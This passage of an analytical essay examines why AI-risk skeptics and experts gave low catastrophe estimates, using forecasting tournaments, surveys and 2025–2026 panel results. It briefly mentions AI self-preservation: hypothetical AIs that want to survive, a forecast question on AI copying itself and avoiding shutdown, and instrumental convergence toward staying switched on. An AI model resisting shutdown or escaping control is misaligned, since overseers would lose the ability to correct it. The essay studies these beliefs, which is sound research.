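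Other skeptics were optimistic because they expected AI to be very capable. Kim argued that AIs that wanted to survive would try to stop anyone from building deadlier ones, and James imagined AIs hunting for misaligned AIs. Blake thought it odd to picture a superintelligence that had a magnificent understanding of the universe but used it only to grab resources. These arguments may be too hopeful, but they don't come from a wish to belittle machines.

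### Splitting an estimate in two

A simple calculation shows how much a doubt about ability can matter. Leaving aside any catastrophe that weaker AI might cause, a catastrophe estimate is the product of two probabilities:

P(catastrophe) = P(AI becomes capable enough) × P(catastrophe, given that it does)

Suppose a skeptic gives AI a 30% chance of becoming capable enough by 2100, and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. The skeptic's estimate of catastrophe is then 0.30 × 0.01, or 0.3%. A worried person who puts the same two chances at 95% and 21% gets 0.95 × 0.21, or about 20%.

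If the skeptic accepts the worried person's view of AI's abilities and changes nothing else, the estimate rises to 0.95 × 0.01, or 0.95%, still far below 20%. Because the two factors are multiplied, it makes sense to compare the estimates as ratios. The worried person's estimate was about 67 times the skeptic's. Correcting the capability figure multiplies the skeptic's estimate by 3.2, and correcting the other figure would multiply it by 21. The capability figure therefore accounts for about a quarter of the gap on a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios count as equal distances, but correcting it closes only about 3% of the gap in percentage points.

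These numbers are invented, and in the participants' own answers, doubt about capability explains even less of the disagreement. If "capable enough" means powerful AI as the study defined it, the skeptics gave the first factor a slightly higher probability than the concerned group did. Dividing each group's final median by its probability of powerful AI gives a second factor of about 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the concerned group. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from different questions, but it suggests that the whole disagreement is about what happens after powerful AI arrives.

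### Capability doubt in the second factor

A different definition of "capable enough" could reverse this result. Suppose it means able to overpower humanity, and that a skeptic gives AI a 1% chance of becoming that capable and a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. The product is 0.12%, the skeptics' median. Compared with the worried person's 95% and 21%, doubt about ability accounts for about nine-tenths of the gap on the logarithmic scale. The same estimate can therefore look like confidence in human safety or doubt about machines, depending on how "capable enough" is defined.

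The belief that killing everyone will stay hard includes an opinion about what an advanced AI could do. Claire, a skeptic, thought that Iqaluit, a Canadian town of nearly 10,000 that people can reach only by air or sea, would almost certainly survive an AI disaster that brought down most of the world. Blake was extremely skeptical that AI would build a Dyson sphere, a structure that surrounds a star to collect its energy, in the next 77 years. The concerned group replied that a superintelligence would find methods no human has thought of, so people's failure to imagine a method is little comfort.

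Claire could be right about Iqaluit without underrating AI. Remote towns are hard to reach, and Gus observed that an all-out nuclear war with today's weapons would probably leave survivors. Both are limits on what any attacker could do with existing technology. They are reasons to doubt what AI could do only if one assumes that it won't invent much better technology by 2100.

The researchers also asked about a disaster that would leave more survivors, in which AI causes the deaths of over 60% of humanity within five years. The skeptics' median was 1%, about ten times their figure for an existential catastrophe, while the concerned group's was 32%. The ratio between the groups' medians fell from about 170 to 32, which removes roughly a third of the gap on a logarithmic scale but leaves most of the disagreement. Doubts that AI would kill the last survivors therefore matter a good deal, although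 some skeptics may have doubted its motive to kill them rather than its ability.

### What would change their minds

The researchers also examined directly whether the skeptics' estimates depended on AI's abilities. They asked participants for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their catastrophe estimates. Participants forecast whether various events would happen by 2030 and what their catastrophe estimate would be if each one did. The researchers then calculated what each estimate would have to be if the event didn't happen.

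| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: skeptics | Skeptics' estimate if it happens | Skeptics' estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves novel maths problems | 10% | 20% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| AI, unasked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 10% | 2% | 0.21% | 0.10% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.00% | 0.10% |
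| AIs kill large, growing numbers of people in two separate events | 5% | 0.25% | 1.30% | 0.10% |

The skeptics thought it twice as likely as the concerned group did that AI would solve novel maths problems, and they were slightly more optimistic about its coding (70%, against 65%). But they expected much less of AI acting on its own than the concerned group did, so if they were discounting machine ability, they doubted AI's independence more than its intelligence.

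Going by these answers, the proofs of 2026 should hardly have changed the median skeptic's estimate, whereas a machine that escaped human control would have raised it tenfold. This is evidence against the claim that these estimates are low because skeptics have a low opinion of machines' intellectual skill. However, the questions were hypothetical, participants spent no more than ten minutes on most of them, and people don't always know what will change their minds. For example, the concerned group often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several of them then lowered their estimates because policymakers had started to pay attention.

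The question about copying, resources and shutdown was the best crux for narrowing the gap between the two groups, but it would close only about 5% of it. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with Blake, who gave a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, and Yael, who gave 22.9%. If evaluators found these abilities, Yael would become more worried and Blake would hardly change, so the gap would widen from about 23 percentage points to 30. If evaluators didn't find them, Yael would become less worried and the gap would shrink to 19. The pair's combined forecast gave a 22% chance that evaluators would find the abilities, so on average the gap would shrink slightly. Most of the convergence would come from concerned people becoming less worried if the abilities weren't found, rather than from skeptics becoming more worried if they were.

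No single event could be expected to move the skeptics very far, because a consistent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone at 0.1%, for example, can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. One skeptic, who started at one in a hundred million, noticed a similar problem during the study. They saw about a 50% chance that the next seven years would change their estimate, almost certainly upwards, and concluded that it must already be too low. They raised it a hundredfold, to one in a million, without any news about AI's abilities.

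### Whose opinion counts

Among the questions that would resolve by 2030, each group found it most informative whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics' question was whether the median superforecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI would reach 5%, and the concerned group's was whether several leading alignment researchers would halve their estimates. The median skeptic wouldn't have changed their own estimate if those researchers had halved theirs.

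That pattern might suggest group loyalty, a possibility Rosenberg and colleagues raise. Because extensive discussion had changed little, they ask how much of people's beliefs comes from explicit argument, how much from worldviews that are hard to put into words, and how much from other, "potentially non-epistemic factors", meaning influences other than evidence. They cite research on motivated cognition but didn't measure anyone's motives, and the suggestion applies equally to both groups.

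They think participants were more likely treating their peers as a source of information. If people whose judgment you trust change their minds, they have probably learned something. Even if loyalty played a part, it would be loyalty to superforecasters or to alignment researchers. Kahan's theory of social pressure fits groups of that size much better than it fits humanity, but then it explains the low estimates without assuming that forecasters wanted to protect human distinctiveness.

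### A danger postponed

The skeptics were much less optimistic about the distant future. At one participant's suggestion, the researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, in which humanity dies out, the population falls by more than half, or people in the typical country rate their lives below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes occurs | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
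| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up. But the totals are close, and most of the difference is in the dates.

People who needed to believe in lasting human superiority would be unlikely to give AI a 30% chance of doing this much damage. The skeptics also didn't sound as if they were postponing the threat until after their own deaths to avoid thinking about it. Several considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one argued that governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as they would to a 25% chance.

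### How the forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress. Among these measures, MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and QuALITY is a test of reading long passages.

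| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. For the Olympiad, the superforecasters had predicted a gold medal in 2035 and the experts in 2030. Capability discounting should produce this kind of error, and the forecasts are on record, so nobody can revise them afterwards. But the four errors aren't really separate, because they all involve the same few years of progress in language models, and a forecaster who failed to foresee that progress would have been wrong on all four.

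The results don't justify trusting the risk estimates of whoever forecast best. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks. Most of the questions were about subjects other than AI, such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy, so the overall score can't show whether the people who most underestimated AI progress also gave the lowest chance of an AI catastrophe. As a group, superforecasters gave lower figures than experts for both, but the two groups also differ in training, in the people they talk to and in how they reason, any of which could affect both answers.

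How much the error should raise a skeptic's estimate depends on whether superforecasters are late by a fixed number of years or by a fixed proportion. They expected the Olympiad gold medal about 13 years after the tournament, and it came after three. If they place every event ten years too late, a tenth of the danger that the skeptics placed between 2100 and 2200 belongs before 2100, assuming the skeptics spread it evenly. The skeptics' 7.6% estimate for bad outcomes this century would then rise to about 8.8%. If superforecasters overestimate every delay by the same proportion, more than fourfold, all of that later danger belongs before 2100, and the estimate would rise to about 20% or more.

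Nobody knows which correction is right, and a fourfold speed-up in passing exams needn't mean a fourfold speed-up in robotics or in gaining political power. Still, the calculation suggests that doubt about capabilities would most plausibly keep an estimate low by making people expect slow progress. The skeptics already accepted that AI could become very dangerous, and James said his view would be substantially different for the 22nd century or later. For someone who thinks this way, underestimating the speed of progress would lower the estimate more than underestimating what machines will eventually be able to do.

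### Expecting slow change

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the skeptics tended to base their priors, the estimates they held before considering the details of the case, on the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group based theirs on the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often been fatal to others, including large mammals on most continents.

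These starting points can produce estimates like the two groups' medians even when people agree about AI's abilities. The skeptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. If there are six steps, each with a one-in-three chance, the chance of all six happening is about 0.14%. The concerned group argued that many things would have to go right for it to survive. If there are six steps, each with a 95% chance, the chance that at least one fails is about 26%. Both calculations assume the steps are independent, which is doubtful because a machine that could get through the first few obstacles would probably find the rest easier. In one of the recorded calls, Blake kept returning to how complicated the world is, and Wesley, from the concerned group, asked "Why does the complexity save you?"

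Assuming that things will change slowly usually works well. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat either a simple rule that nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. Superforecasters have earned their title mainly on short-term questions. In one large forecasting competition, the average question was open for 214 days, and over that period the best guess is often that things will stay much as they are. People who win by making that guess may also make it about a technology that changes much faster.

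The tournament's climate questions offer a useful comparison because they don't bear on what makes humans distinctive. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50. It cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, superforecasters predicted 0.32 million tonnes a year and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts on both questions, as they did on AI. The same caution that made their forecasts less accurate than the experts' on AI made them more accurate on climate technology, where human pride can't explain it.

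Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology and too pessimistic about AI. A general expectation of slow change doesn't explain that contrast by itself, but forecasters who expected all technologies to advance at a moderate pace would make both mistakes. Hydrogen plants and carbon-capture machines need years of construction and a lot of money, while a developer can release a better language model to everyone at once. A defender of the identity explanation could still cite the contrast, since AI is the one technology that threatens human standing.

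Expecting slow change can therefore explain the underestimates without any motive to protect human distinctiveness, though it doesn't rule out that motive. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could ask the same people to forecast both AI's progress at skills in which people take pride and the progress of fast-moving technologies that don't imitate people, such as gene sequencing. Forecasters who merely expect slow change should underestimate both, while those protecting human distinctiveness should underestimate AI's progress more, especially if being human matters a great deal to them.

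## AI experts' catastrophe estimates as capabilities grew in 2025 and 2026

The skeptics of 2022 and 2023 gave their near-zero estimates before most of the AI progress that superforecasters failed to foresee. If doubt about AI's abilities was holding catastrophe estimates down, the estimates should have risen during 2025 and 2026, as that doubt became harder to sustain. AI experts are a good test because they almost certainly noticed the progress. A survey published in January 2025 recorded what some of them believed at the start of this period.

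### What 111 experts believed

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a large machine-learning conference. About one in ten replied. Two-thirds of respondents were academics, and the rest included people in industry and a few safety researchers. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

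Respondents rated a list of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The last three columns give each group's average.

| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
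| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Doubt about AI's abilities was clearly common, though the first statement is an imprecise measure of it, because two people who both expect AGI in 2060 could disagree about whether that is too far away to worry about. People can also call the risks overstated without thinking them negligible. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with that and also called the risks overstated.

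The beliefs fell into two clusters. People who thought the risks were overstated tended to think that future AIs will be tools without goals and that people can always turn them off. People who expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field describes the belief that AGI is too far away as highly correlated with other beliefs. But neither that statement nor the one about existing methods was among the five with the strongest correlations, which all concerned AI's goals, people's control over it, or the risk itself. On this evidence, experts' beliefs about AI's goals seem to matter at least as much as their beliefs about its abilities.

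People who saw AI as a controllable tool also tended to want AGI sooner. AGI as Field defined it would be a better scientist than any person, so this preference is odd for anyone troubled by the thought of machines overtaking humans. Some who wanted AGI may have doubted that they would get it.

Field didn't ask about human distinctiveness. The closest statement was that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare of their own that people should care about, and 57% agreed. Answers to it had little correlation with the other beliefs, although someone who wants to keep humans distinct from machines might be expected to reject the statement and also play down the danger. This is a poor test, because people can care about the welfare of dogs, and so perhaps of AIs, and still think humans are special.

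### Whether the least concerned knew less

Field suggests that skepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever their main goal. Of those who knew the idea well or fairly well, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of the others.

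Familiarity with instrumental convergence was only weakly linked to concern about catastrophe. It correlated at −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, which explains about 5% of the variation in answers. Safety researchers alone may account for some of that correlation, because they learn the vocabulary for their jobs and were by far the most worried group. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts, so a skeptic could argue that alarm comes from knowing too little about how the systems work.

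Field also had people read a short passage and then rate the statements again. Some read the AI researcher Stuart Russell's summary of the case for concern, and others read a news story that didn't mention AGI. Views shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. If people were unconcerned only because they hadn't encountered the arguments, Russell's passage should have shifted their views more. But it took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people, divided among four passages, got that far in the survey. Field's explanation has more trouble accounting for the skeptical superforecasters, who spent a median of 80 hours with the arguments and barely changed their views.

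Better models in 2025 and 2026 should have raised the catastrophe estimates of experts who had thought AI too weak to be dangerous, but shouldn't by themselves have changed estimates that were low because experts didn't know what instrumental convergence is. These two explanations for low estimates are hard to separate completely, because AI's progress also brought more public argument about its dangers, and some experts will have learned the term that way.

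### How far the forecasts moved

In March 2025, the best AI models could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. By November 2026, the best public models could complete about half of the tasks that take up to 27 hours, and this task length was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation organisation METR.

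The best record of how experts responded is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Since the summer of 2025, the institute has repeatedly asked more than 300 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, for forecasts about AI. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the panel's first forecasts, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. This happened in 2026, with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The forecast was not dismissive, and the early proof doesn't make it wrong, but someone who gave those odds for 2040 can't have thought it likely by 2026. Most of the panel's forecasts also fell far short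 of what the heads of AI companies predicted.

The experts expected too little progress on shorter-term questions. The median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded from new results that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

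The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a similar case from the spring of 2026. The panel forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. The median expert also expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030. If this measure grew as fast as the one METR reported in November, it would go from three hours to eight in about five months.

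People who follow AI professionally and believe in its progress also underestimated it, or thought they had. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete 24-hour tasks half the time. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the prediction much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The November figure of up to 27 hours makes the prediction look about right, though METR had by then switched to a new and harder set of tasks.

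Some people stopped doubting that AI could match a skill of their own. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models still couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and wondered whether they were poorly suited to forecasting. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he judged that AI forecasters were now close to human performance, partly because a system able to solve important open problems in mathematics could evidently produce new insights. He also works with a company that builds AI forecasters, so he stood to gain as well as lose from this progress.

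The panel's broader expectations changed little as AI capabilities grew. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% moved further up and 11% moved further down.

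The superforecasters, who had started lower than the experts, moved about twice as far and nearly caught up, as one would expect if they were correcting an earlier doubt. But the scale measures AI's effect on society, so someone could be very impressed by the new models and still leave their answer at 8 because they expect hospitals and governments to adopt the models slowly.

The spring survey also asked about AGI, this time defined as a commercial system that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in their jobs, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that such a system would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Together, these answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. The median superforecaster gave the same 80% and a date of 2047. The panel had no earlier answers to this question, so the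 dates can't show how much anyone's forecast had changed.

The question resolves when more than half of the panellists agree that AGI exists. Because of the AI effect, that agreement could come years after the ability does. A panellist who expects colleagues to be slow to agree should therefore give a later date, even if they have no doubts about what the machines can do.

### What experts expect if progress is fast

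Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe, defined as one that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' estimates that assume neither scenario, and forecasts that four leading AI models made in September.

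| Chance of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Median of four AI models, no assumption | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave 12% for almost the same event by 2100. Different experts gave the 5%, and the choice of experts can easily change a median that much, so the difference doesn't show that estimates fell while AI was improving enormously. The panel doesn't appear to have answered the catastrophe question before. The natural test has therefore found a small rise in how important experts expect AI to be, but no result yet on whether they think a catastrophe has become more likely.

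The two scenarios are the next best evidence, because the same people gave an estimate for each. The median estimate was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress for 2050 and 2100, and about twelve times as high for 2030. Experts evidently think the danger depends on what AI can do, so anyone who wrongly expects slow progress will give an estimate that is too low by their own standards.

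The scenarios also suggest that a median expert who became certain of rapid progress would raise their estimate of such a catastrophe by 2100 from 5% to 10%. That is a large change for policymakers, but the expert would still see a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe in a world where machines equal or beat the best humans at everything by 2030. Most of that confidence must come from something other than a low opinion of machines. Some forecasters said they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before one could kill a tenth of humanity.

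The speed of progress, rather than the machines' ability, may have raised the estimates in the rapid scenario. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress is riskier because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. On that view, the same machines would be less dangerous if they arrived in 2070. The answers were also hypothetical, and people asked about slow and rapid progress side by side may feel that their two estimates should differ.

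Comparing the panel's three groups gives some further evidence that expecting weak AI tends to go with expecting little harm. The harm in this table is a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050.

| | Superforecasters | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2028 | 2030 | 2037 |
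| Chance of the smaller harm event by 2050 | 70% | 62% | 35% |
| Share expecting AI to be good for the US over 20 years | 69.8% | 57.5% | 42.0% |

The groups that expected faster progress also thought the harm event more likely. Superforecasters gave the highest estimates of both, although in 2022 they had expected less progress than the experts. With only three groups, which differ in many other ways, the pattern could easily be a coincidence. The last row also makes it harder to explain by fear, because the public expected the least progress and gave the lowest chance of a disaster, yet was the least hopeful about AI overall. Someone can dislike what AI is doing to ordinary life, as people who feel it threatens their humanity presumably do, without expecting it to kill anyone.

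The AI models' forecasts are higher than the experts' on every date in the first table. The difference is not a good measure of human bias, although a supporter of the distinctiveness theory might take it as one because a language model has no human standing to defend. The four models disagreed widely, with forecasts for 2050 ranging from 1.5%, which is below the median expert's, to 7.5%. They also answered three months after the experts, following a summer of striking results. The models' own forecasts did rise with assumed capability. Their estimate for 2030 was 1.42 times as high under the assumption that AI would progress faster over the next six months than they rated likely.

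A second round of the catastrophe question would be a much better test, because the panel follows the same people over time. Its last round closed months before the Riemann proof and METR's update. If doubt about AI's capabilities was holding estimates down, the panellists who had most underestimated AI should now raise their estimates most. An unchanged average wouldn't rule this out, because events other than AI's progress also affect the answers. For example, on 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. Signs that governments would act reassured some worried forecasters in 2023, and such signs could offset the effect of AI's progress on the estimates.

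None of these waves measured belief in human distinctiveness. The closest questions, in the spring survey, were about whether AI would make people better or worse at thinking creatively and forming relationships. Those questions concern AI's effects on people, and someone can worry that AI will weaken human creativity without believing that machines lack creativity. Adding a few questions about how much being human matters to each panellist would show whether those who care most about it also made the lowest forecasts.

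### Fast progress without superintelligence

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, the computer scientists Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), well-known critics of AI alarm, call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They disagree with people who predict that superintelligence will remake the world within a few years, because they think the pace will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. For example, an AI system might find a promising drug in a day, but the clinical trials would still take years.

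Two of the three, Narayanan and Kapoor, had taken a similar position in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, and objected to utopian and dystopian writers who treat it as something like a separate species. They said explicitly that they didn't mean to understate AI's impact by calling it "normal". They disagree with people alarmed about AI mostly over how its abilities turn into effects on the world.

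Kapoor and colleagues do doubt AI's ability on open-ended tasks. They see a "growing chasm" between how well it does on these and on tasks with checkable answers. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. METR's November update supports this view, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

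This skepticism about capabilities is based on evidence, so it is hard to call it discounting. It is also open to correction, because Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests on new models. The gap they describe leaves judgment and originality to humans, and people like to claim those qualities for themselves, which might make the finding more welcome than it should be. But the gap also has a technical reason. Developers can't easily reward a model for good answers when nobody can quickly tell whether a new research direction was good.

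How far Kapoor and colleagues' argument should lower a catastrophe estimate depends on who has to cooperate for the harm to happen. A hospital can take years to adopt an AI system, which delays any harm from the system's mistakes as well as its benefits. Someone using AI to attack a power grid can act without waiting for a clinical trial or a committee's approval. Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available, and they don't rely on slow institutions to contain these models. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defence and want to make it central.
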